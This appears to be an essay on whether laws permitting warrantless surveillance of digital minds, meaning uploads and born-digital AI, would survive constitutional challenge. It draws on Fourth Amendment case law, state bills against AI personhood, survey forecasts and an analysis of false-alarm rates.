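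Mistakes would be harder to correct because the inspectors would not remember what they had seen. If they examined a million innocent minds a day and wrongly reported one in a thousand, they would accuse a thousand of them every day. Officials could save a copy of each accused mind and run the inspection again, but they would then hold a complete record of that mind, which the forgetting was meant to prevent.

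The inspector may have interests of its own. Bostrom and Shulman believe that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. If each inspector were a conscious copy that existed for only one job, the system would also create enormous numbers of very short lives. Shulman and Bostrom worry about such short lives in the digital economy generally, because owners could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a newer one.

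In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg of Oxford described emulated people as extremely vulnerable, because anyone with access to the machine could copy, change or erase them. The machine could also record everything they did, along with the complete state of their brains. Such a recording might not be readable at first, since engineers might learn to copy a brain before they understood it, but a government could store it until they did. An inspector that forgot what it saw would offer little protection if the computer's owner kept a full record.

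### Equal status, unequal rules

Bostrom and Shulman, who want society to be able to monitor the hardware that digital minds run on, also defend equality between digital and biological minds. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on a computer and the other in a brain. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that came into existence in different ways, so a born-digital mind would not rank below an upload. They say the most important purpose of these principles is to prevent digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste".

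They reconcile this with unequal rules by separating moral status from treatment. A hospital may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient, who will benefit from it for longer, without implying that an older patient matters less. Digital minds are much easier to copy than humans, so they may need different rules on reproduction. A government might also limit the political power of minds that someone had illegally mass-produced.

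Copying makes voting rights for digital people a serious problem. If a city has 100,000 human voters and a company runs 200,000 copies of one loyal mind, letting every copy vote would give the company control of the city. Other rights would cause less trouble. Digital people might have a right to end their own existence, to be free from torture, to earn wages, to own property or to sue. None of these is a right against being searched, though a digital person who owned the computer she ran on could perhaps object to a search of it.

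The distinction between status and treatment is sound, but "practical reasons" for unequal treatment are easy to find, and the officials who registered criminal tribes had them too. Most of Bostrom and Shulman's own examples depend on a difference in what a mind needs or can do, which suggests a stricter test, that unequal treatment should require such a difference. Limits on copying would pass this test, but a power to search every upload would not obviously pass, since many uploads would have roughly the abilities and needs of the humans they came from.

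Bostrom and Shulman also accept that society may have to narrow the principles to keep them politically feasible and broadly acceptable. This is realistic, but it means the majority's discomfort can weaken principles meant to protect digital minds from the majority.

### Forecasts of public support

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They counted a computer system as a digital mind only if it could have subjective experience and could benefit or suffer roughly as much as a human. The median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that someone would create one by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

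Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems that learn from data. If they are right, the first digital minds to face surveillance will be such AI systems rather than brain simulations.

The participants also forecast what the public would think ten years after the first digital mind appeared, assuming that this happened by 2040:

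| Belief | Median forecast of public support |
|---|---|
| Digital minds exist | 60% |
| They should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| They should also have civil rights, such as owning themselves | 30% |

Inspections to prevent abuse are a form of protection from harm, while a right to refuse an inspector is closer to a civil right. Given the gap between the last two rows, voters might support inspections more readily than a right to refuse them. The survey did not test this, since it asked about civil rights in general.

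Caviola and Saad also asked whether work to keep AI safe for humans would conflict with work to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds. On average, participants leaned very slightly towards thinking the two would support each other. Some listed monitoring among the safety measures that could harm digital minds. Others noted that methods for reading an AI's internal states could also reveal whether it was suffering.

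These forecasts are guesses about events with no close precedent. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, so the public may be less sympathetic than the table suggests.

### Rules based on what an inference does

Another approach regulates the conclusions people draw about minds, whatever evidence they use, rather than who may look inside them. California and Colorado legally protect neural data, which comes from measuring a person's nervous system, but an employer could avoid such a rule by inferring the same things from someone's writing.

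Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, gives the example of a job applicant whom a computer labels emotionally unstable. The label could come from a headset that records brain signals or from the applicant's old posts online, but the employer may use it in the same way. Horiuchi proposes rules that apply in both cases, when three conditions are met:

- Technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label or similar output.
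- Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides.
- The output can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person.

The output does not have to be accurate, because a false label can lead to someone losing a job and an accurate one can expose a person's secret or help others manipulate them. The source of the data still affects how strict the rules are, since an implant is more intrusive than a questionnaire.

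Horiuchi sorts permitted uses into three tiers of duties. The lightest covers voluntary uses such as a private mood diary. The middle tier adds safeguards for continuous monitoring, invasive devices and vulnerable people. The strictest applies to major decisions, including those about jobs and policing, and to cases where refusing would have severe consequences or a mistake could do serious, lasting harm. Horiuchi presumes that some other practices should be banned, so they fall outside the tiers.

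Horiuchi's examples concern humans, but a rule like this would suit digital minds better than a neural-data law, since an upload has no nervous system to measure. Suppose police scan an upload for hostile intentions, and she will lose access to her server if she refuses. Horiuchi treats intention as an especially sensitive attribute, policing counts as a major decision, and the upload has no real alternative. The proposal would therefore presume the scan unlawful, even if police had told her about it. Police would have to show that they had legal authority, that the scan was necessary and proportionate, and that nothing less restrictive would work.

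By contrast, these rules would probably not apply to an inspection that only counted the minds on a computer, because nobody would be using it to make claims about what any of them was thinking. That would allow some of the protective monitoring that Bostrom and Shulman want.

The proposal is untested. It builds on a nonbinding 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The recommendation protects only persons, and several American states have already tried to settle whether an AI can be one.

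### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything, such as a corporation, that can hold legal rights and duties. Between 2022 and September 2026, legislators in twelve states introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it cannot be conscious, or both. Four of the bills became law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

| State | Year | Effect of the law |
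|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, objects or the environment |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's laws; sources disagree on whether this is a ban |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals or the environment |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" |

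*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) does not count North Dakota's bill as a ban, because legislators removed an explicit ban before passing it, but AI Frontiers does. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the four enacted laws that AI Frontiers listed in September.

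The first laws were mainly about nature and animals. The sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with rights and a tree that owned itself. Later bills deal with AI more directly, and some go beyond personhood. Ohio's would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Ohio bill's sponsor said he was sure AI would never have inner experience because only humans bear the image of God. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many of the bills share nearly identical wording and have met almost no organised opposition.

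Supporters also have practical reasons. They do not want a company to escape liability by blaming its software, or an AI to use legal rights to accumulate wealth. AI Frontiers takes these worries seriously but argues for narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting. It adds that a capable AI with property to lose might have more reason to obey the law.

The laws have little immediate effect, because no American court treats an AI as a person. None of them appears to have been written with uploads in mind, and it is uncertain whether they would apply to one. The sponsor of Utah's bill said it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". An upload might argue that she is a human being, and officials might reply that she is artificial intelligence. State legislators also cannot decide who counts as a person under the US Constitution, or whether courts would permit the monitoring.

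A state could monitor digital minds for their protection even if it denied them legal personhood. States already punish cruelty to animals, which are not legal persons either. Inspectors could similarly check on digital minds, which would have no right to refuse. If legislators declared that AI cannot be conscious, they would undermine even this protection, because they would have ruled out the suffering that inspectors were meant to prevent.

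None of the laws or bills that Tony Rost examined in The Regulatory Review includes an expiry date or a scientific review. He proposes making legislators renew such laws after ten years, or review them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain took a more flexible approach to animals by setting up a committee to advise Parliament on their sentience as the evidence develops.

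### Current AI systems

Developers already inspect AI systems more closely than governments inspect people, and the systems have no recognised claim to privacy. Companies record what their models write and study the activity inside them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on emotion-like patterns in one of its models that influence the model's behaviour, though the researchers cautioned that these do not show whether the model feels anything. Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason would weaken if developers found a reliable way to check a model's values, but a surveillance tier based on hardware would still apply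 to models that passed the check.

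## Whether the courts' reasons extend to a class defined by hardware

Suppose Congress recognises digital minds as legal persons and then passes a law to monitor them. The law lets officials inspect, without a warrant or suspicion, the running state of any person who runs on silicon, meaning everything in the person's memory and every computation in progress. The power begins when the mind first runs and lasts as long as it runs, and nobody can petition to be exempted. Congress says the purpose is to prevent serious harm.

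No court has considered a law like this, so any prediction of how judges would treat it is an inference from the human cases. Reading a digital mind would probably count as a search, since attaching a GPS device to Torrey Grady did. A hosting company's ownership of the computer probably wouldn't change that, because *Chatrie* protected a man's phone location records even though Google held them. But the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the justices in that case left a lower court to decide whether the police warrant was reasonable. Most of the argument about digital minds would also be about reasonableness.

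The table compares the imagined law with the programmes that governments have actually run.

| Class | Entry | Justification | Individual assessment | Exit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parolees in California | Conviction, then release | Unfinished sentence; reoffending | None before a search | End of supervision | Courts, mostly in criminal appeals |
| Registrants in Michigan | Conviction | Public safety | None | End of a fixed term; for many, none | Courts, in civil suits |
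| Non-citizens in the US | Living there without citizenship | Control of immigration | None before registration | Naturalisation or departure | Courts, which defer to Congress |
| Welfare applicants in San Diego | Application | Checking eligibility | None before a visit | Giving up the claim | Courts |
| "Criminal tribes" in British India | Usually birth | Supposedly inherited crime | Only if a person objected | At officials' discretion | Officials only |
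| Travelling people in France | Having no fixed home, often from birth | Crime; finding people without an address | None | Settling down | Constitutional court, from 2012 |
| Uploads (imagined) | Having one's brain copied | Danger of the class | None | None | Courts |
| Born-digital minds (imagined) | Creation | Danger of the class | None | None | Courts |

Born-digital minds would enter and leave a monitored class in a way that looks more like the Criminal Tribes Act than like parole. That is a reason to be suspicious of the monitoring, but a court would still have to ask whether any reason judges have accepted for watching other classes applies to them.

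### Custody after conviction

Donald Samson had little privacy because he was serving a sentence. The same reason applies to digital persons who are serving one, and it might still apply to a convict after uploading. If Jeremy Payne's brain were copied onto a computer while he was on parole, the upload would remember the crime, and a judge might well hold that changing hardware does not end a sentence. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds people responsible for what they did earlier in life, and suggest that closely related digital minds might similarly share responsibilities. If Payne survived the copying, a court would have to decide whether both he and the upload were on parole.

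Most uploads would have no criminal conviction, and a new born-digital mind would have no past. Congress could not supply the missing conviction by making it a crime to be digital. The Supreme Court held in *Robinson v. California* (1962) that a state could not punish someone simply for being addicted to narcotics, and being made of silicon involves even less conduct than being addicted.

Criminal sentences also end, while the imagined law sets no end to the monitoring. Even a fixed term would need rethinking for a fast mind, because three years on parole would feel like 3,000 to one running at a thousand times human speed.

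### Consent to hosting

An upload could sign a form consenting to monitoring before anyone copied her brain. If she was healthy and could have stayed as she was, her consent would count for more than Samson's, since California would have searched him whether he signed or not. If she was dying and the copy was her only chance of going on, her position would be closer to his.

A government would more likely rely on hosting. Digital minds need computers and electricity, which officials could provide on condition that the minds accept inspection. In *Wyman v. James*, Justice Blackmun reasoned that a mother who turned away her caseworker was merely in the position of someone who had never applied for welfare. Losing that money was a severe penalty, but Barbara James could at least have looked for work or asked relatives for help. A digital mind that refuses hosting stops running. Somebody might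 restart it from a saved copy, so refusal is not quite death, but the mind would presumably face the same condition again. Horiuchi argues that a right to refuse is worth little when refusal has severe consequences or there is no equivalent alternative, and the digital mind's choice seems a very clear example.

The argument is even weaker if the upload pays a private company for hosting, because she then receives no public benefit and the government is attaching a condition to her continued existence.

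A born-digital mind has no equivalent of declining to apply, since it could have avoided the monitoring only by never existing. Its makers could also design it to agree. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, even for a mind as capable as an adult human. A judge who accepted such a mind's signature would be relying on a choice its makers had made.

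### Power over non-members

Congress would have its best chance in an American court if it could treat digital persons as foreigners, because *Mathews v. Diaz* lets it make rules for non-citizens that it could not make for citizens. An upload of an American has a good argument that it is still a citizen, since under *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967) Congress cannot take citizenship from someone who has not given it up. Officials might reply that the citizen died and the upload is a new person, but that reply would be weaker if they also held the upload liable for the dead citizen's taxes.

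A born-digital mind is in a weaker position. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States", and a judge could easily decide that starting a program is not a birth. The mind would then be stateless. Its host could move it to a server abroad within seconds, perhaps without asking it, and *Verdugo-Urquidez* suggests that the Fourth Amendment would give it little or no protection there.

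Even so, the immigration cases do not go as far as the imagined law would need. The registration rulings allowed officials to demand forms, photographs and fingerprints. In *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled for a Mexican citizen with a work permit after border officers searched his car without a warrant or probable cause, about twenty-five miles from the border. Congress's power over immigration did not justify that search, so it probably does not justify searching a mind. The European judges in *Huber* also distinguished managing residence from fighting crime, and the imagined law is about crime.

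### Regulation of a dangerous category

In *Smith v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let Alaska treat sex offenders as a dangerous class without assessing whether each was still dangerous. Congress could describe a law monitoring digital minds as the same sort of preventive regulation. It could add, following *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe*, that nobody needs a hearing because the only relevant fact is the hardware a person runs on.

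But everyone on Alaska's registry had committed a crime, and the state's claims about risk, though based on weak figures, concerned people who had offended before. Nobody has such figures for digital persons, because no digital persons exist. By monitoring uploads as a class, Congress would be asserting that a woman with forty years of blameless conduct became dangerous when she changed hardware. If the copy is accurate, her record is still good evidence about her. A born-digital mind starts with no record, which is a fair reason to be cautious at first but a poor reason to inspect it forever.

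Alaska also collected information from registrants without searching them, and Grady's case shows that a search must be reasonable even if the programme is civil. The registry cases would therefore support a list of digital persons and their hosts much better than they would support inspections of those persons' memories.

### Inspecting the premises instead

A careful legislature might avoid mentioning persons by licensing data centres and letting officials inspect any computer capable of running a mind. It could rely on cases about landlords, junkyards and hotels.

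In November 1963, a housing inspector on a routine annual visit to a San Francisco apartment building learned from the manager that a tenant, Roland Camara, was living in the back of his ground-floor premises. The building's permit did not allow this. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), Justice White wrote that Camara was entitled to insist on a warrant. Without one, he could not tell whether the inspector had authority to come in or where that authority stopped. White also thought it odd to protect people fully only when officials suspected them of a crime.

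White then made the warrant easy to get. Inspectors did not need to suspect a problem in a particular home; the age of a neighbourhood's buildings or the time since the last visit could be enough. He defended this partly because no other method would reliably find hidden dangers such as faulty wiring, and partly because the inspections were "neither personal in nature nor aimed at the discovery of evidence of crime". On this reasoning, a judge could approve a warrant to check every data centre in a city for fire risks or unlicensed minds. But reading the minds would be personal and, under the imagined law, aimed at crime.

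Some businesses do not even get the warrant. In 1982, five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the cars he had bought. He had neither. They checked serial numbers and found stolen vehicles. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), six of the nine justices upheld the search. Blackmun wrote that owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy, and that officials may inspect them without a warrant on three conditions:

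- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
- The law tells owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

The exception applied even though the inspectors were police officers and might find evidence of ordinary crimes. New York's highest court later rejected it under the state constitution.

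Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a hotel must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before the city can punish it for refusing. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. She wrote that hotels pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

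The Supreme Court has used nuclear power as an example of a new industry so hazardous that warrantless inspections need not wait for a long history of regulation, and hosting digital minds might pose a similar risk. The Tenth Circuit discusses that example in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024). Scott Johnson trains other people's bird dogs on the Kansas homestead where he and his wife live. State inspectors could arrive unannounced and without a warrant, and the law treated his acceptance of a licence as consent. The court sent the case back for trial because it wanted practical evidence that requiring warrants would not work. It was not satisfied by the argument that a kennel owner might hide something while officials went to get one.

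Kansas could not supply that evidence. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), inspectors had been able to seek warrants since 2012 but had never used one for a routine visit. No boarding or training kennel had refused entry since 2018. Judge Kathryn Vratil ended the surprise inspections of these kennels and barred Kansas from making such inspections a condition of a licence. Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional* quotes her warning that the state's logic "could essentially turn any industry into a closely regulated one".

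The Kansas inspections were meant to protect the dogs, much as Bostrom and Shulman want inspectors to protect digital minds. The Tenth Circuit held that a general concern for animals was not enough, because customers already had good reasons to check how Johnson treated their dogs. An upload who pays for hosting could also complain or move. A born-digital mind that belongs to its host has no outside owner to complain for it and may be unable to complain for itself, so the case for protective inspections is much stronger for such a mind.

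Burger and Johnson both ran the businesses that officials wanted to inspect. In a data centre, the host has chosen a regulated trade, but the minds only live there. San Francisco did not claim that the landlord's consent covered Camara's rooms, and the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. This suggests that a host's licence should let officials enter the building to count minds, test security and look for illegal copies, but not search the minds themselves. A mind that owned its computer would be more like a householder. The Tenth Circuit noted that people who run a regulated business at home can lose some of their protection there, but a mind that only runs itself would hardly count as a business.

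### False alarms in a population of one million

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 digital persons are committing serious offences, and that the inspection flags 99 per cent of offenders and clears 99 per cent of everyone else.

| | Offenders | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Cleared | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About one in 102 of the people flagged is an offender. Before the inspection, the chance that a given person was offending was only one in 10,000, so the result is informative, but it would be a very weak reason to arrest anyone.

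Officials could inspect the flagged people again. If the errors were independent, about 98 offenders and 100 others would fail both inspections. But software that misreads a harmless mind will probably misread it again if nothing has changed, so the second inspection would need a different method.

Individual suspicion would help much more. Suppose ordinary detective work narrowed the search to 10,000 people, including all 100 offenders. The same inspection would find 99 of the offenders and flag only 99 innocent people, and officials would not inspect the other 990,000.

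The result depends heavily on how common offending is. If 10,000 of the million were offenders, the inspection would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 others, so half of those flagged would be offenders. A government would need a rough estimate of the true rate before it could show that the programme worked. It could get one from a short trial with volunteers, though offenders would be unlikely to volunteer.

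Courts disagree about whether a government has to show this, as the different outcomes in Samson and Grady suggest. The Indianapolis police arrested about nine per cent of the drivers they stopped at roadblocks, but lost in court because of the roadblocks' purpose, not their success rate. The imagined inspections would find roughly one offender for every 10,000 people searched, and a judge weighing intrusion against public benefit would probably notice how much lower that rate is.

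### Review, comparison and suspect classes

European judges would probably object first to the lack of any review. In *F and Thompson*, the UK Supreme Court held that registered offenders must have a chance to show that they are no longer dangerous. Parliament could easily add a review to a law like this one, but would find it harder to decide what the review should assess. A registrant can point to fifteen years without an offence, but a digital person who is in the class because of her hardware has no relevant change to point to unless the review considers her actual risk. Legislators could have used that test from the start. The waiting period before a review would also matter, because one week would feel like nineteen years to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human.

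The Belmarsh case suggests comparing digital persons with others who pose the same risk. An upload who runs at ordinary speed and makes no copies can do little that she could not have done at a keyboard before she was uploaded. A human in charge of ten thousand AI agents might be far more dangerous, yet a law aimed at digital persons would not cover him. A government would struggle to explain the difference if its concern was danger. It might respond by monitoring the human as well, much as Parliament did with British suspects after the Belmarsh ruling. Some born-digital minds may have no human equivalent, and for them the comparison would be with other machines of similar power.

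An equal protection claim would depend largely on the level of scrutiny the court applied. An upload could argue for strict scrutiny because she cannot change her substrate, may not be able to vote, and belongs to a group that several state legislatures have voted almost unanimously not to recognise as persons. The state could respond that substrate affects some things that laws may reasonably address, above all copying. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant for decades to add to its list of protected classes.

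A digital person may be able to challenge heavier surveillance without persuading a court that substrate is like race. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply a stricter test to laws about people with intellectual disabilities, partly because the disability could be relevant to many legitimate policies. It still ruled against a Texas city that required a special permit for a group home for them but not for a fraternity house or an ordinary nursing home, because the city's reasons did not explain the difference. A digital person could similarly ask why a human with the same abilities is exempt from the surveillance, though judges applying the ordinary test usually accept much weaker reasons than the Court required in *Cleburne*.

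### Copying, speed and scale

Copying is a serious reason to treat digital minds differently. One offender could become ten thousand overnight, and arresting one copy would leave the others free. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of individual punishment may not deter a group whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. But copying also makes inspection more intrusive, because an official who reads one copy learns most of what is in the others, and it makes mistakes larger, because a false alarm about one copy would apply to all of them. Officials could deal with much of the danger by licensing copying, which would not require reading anyone's memories.

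The speed of digital minds strengthens the argument for acting without a warrant. Joseph Griffin's probation supervisor waited two hours before setting out. In that time, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would have nearly twelve weeks to finish a crime or hide the evidence. Camara's case already allows inspections without a warrant in an emergency. But speed does not explain why officials should search people they have no reason to suspect. In the Los Angeles case, the justices suggested that police could guard a hotel's register until a judge heard the dispute. Officials could similarly pause a suspected mind, which may be gentler than searching it immediately. The mind would experience no delay, though it would miss whatever happened in the meantime, and a digital judge might keep the pause very short.

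The scale of possible harm is probably the strongest argument for the law. Bostrom and Shulman think cyberattacks may make it easier for one attacker to strike many targets at once, and that much of the expected damage may come from rare disasters. If even one of the 99 offenders flagged in the example could kill a million people, investigating 9,999 false alarms might seem reasonable. The Indianapolis ruling also did not rule out roadblocks in an emergency.

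The danger a digital mind poses depends on which systems it can access. An upload who translates novels on a single server poses less danger than a mind that runs a power grid. The Supreme Court has allowed drug tests without suspicion for people in especially dangerous jobs, and a similar rule could cover anyone, human or digital, who controls critical machinery. A permanent power to monitor every digital person would be much broader than such a rule.

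### An inspection that leaks nothing

The law's defenders would have their best answer on privacy in the forgetting inspector, which reports crimes and forgets everything else. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that police who have lawfully stopped a car may walk a drug-sniffing dog around it without suspecting drugs, because a sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. The inspector would similarly reveal only crimes. It might even intrude less than the Indianapolis roadblocks, where police also used a dog but had to stop every driver, because a digital inspection need not interrupt anyone.

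The comparison is weaker than it appears because the dog stays outside the car and smells what escapes from it, while the inspector reads everything inside the mind and then forgets most of it. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court ruled that officers had carried out a search when they brought a drug dog onto a man's porch. The inspector's reports would also be unreliable, since about 99 of every 100 would be false at the error rates in the example. Each false report might lead investigators to search an innocent person's mind more fully, and they would remember what they read.

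Inspectors also need access to digital minds, and permanent access to every mind would be an obvious target for attackers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that in a mostly digital society, a security breach could allow attackers to murder or alter minds on a huge scale. Attackers could also keep any information that the official inspector had promised to forget. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide, so the minds best able to escape inspection could include the most capable criminals.
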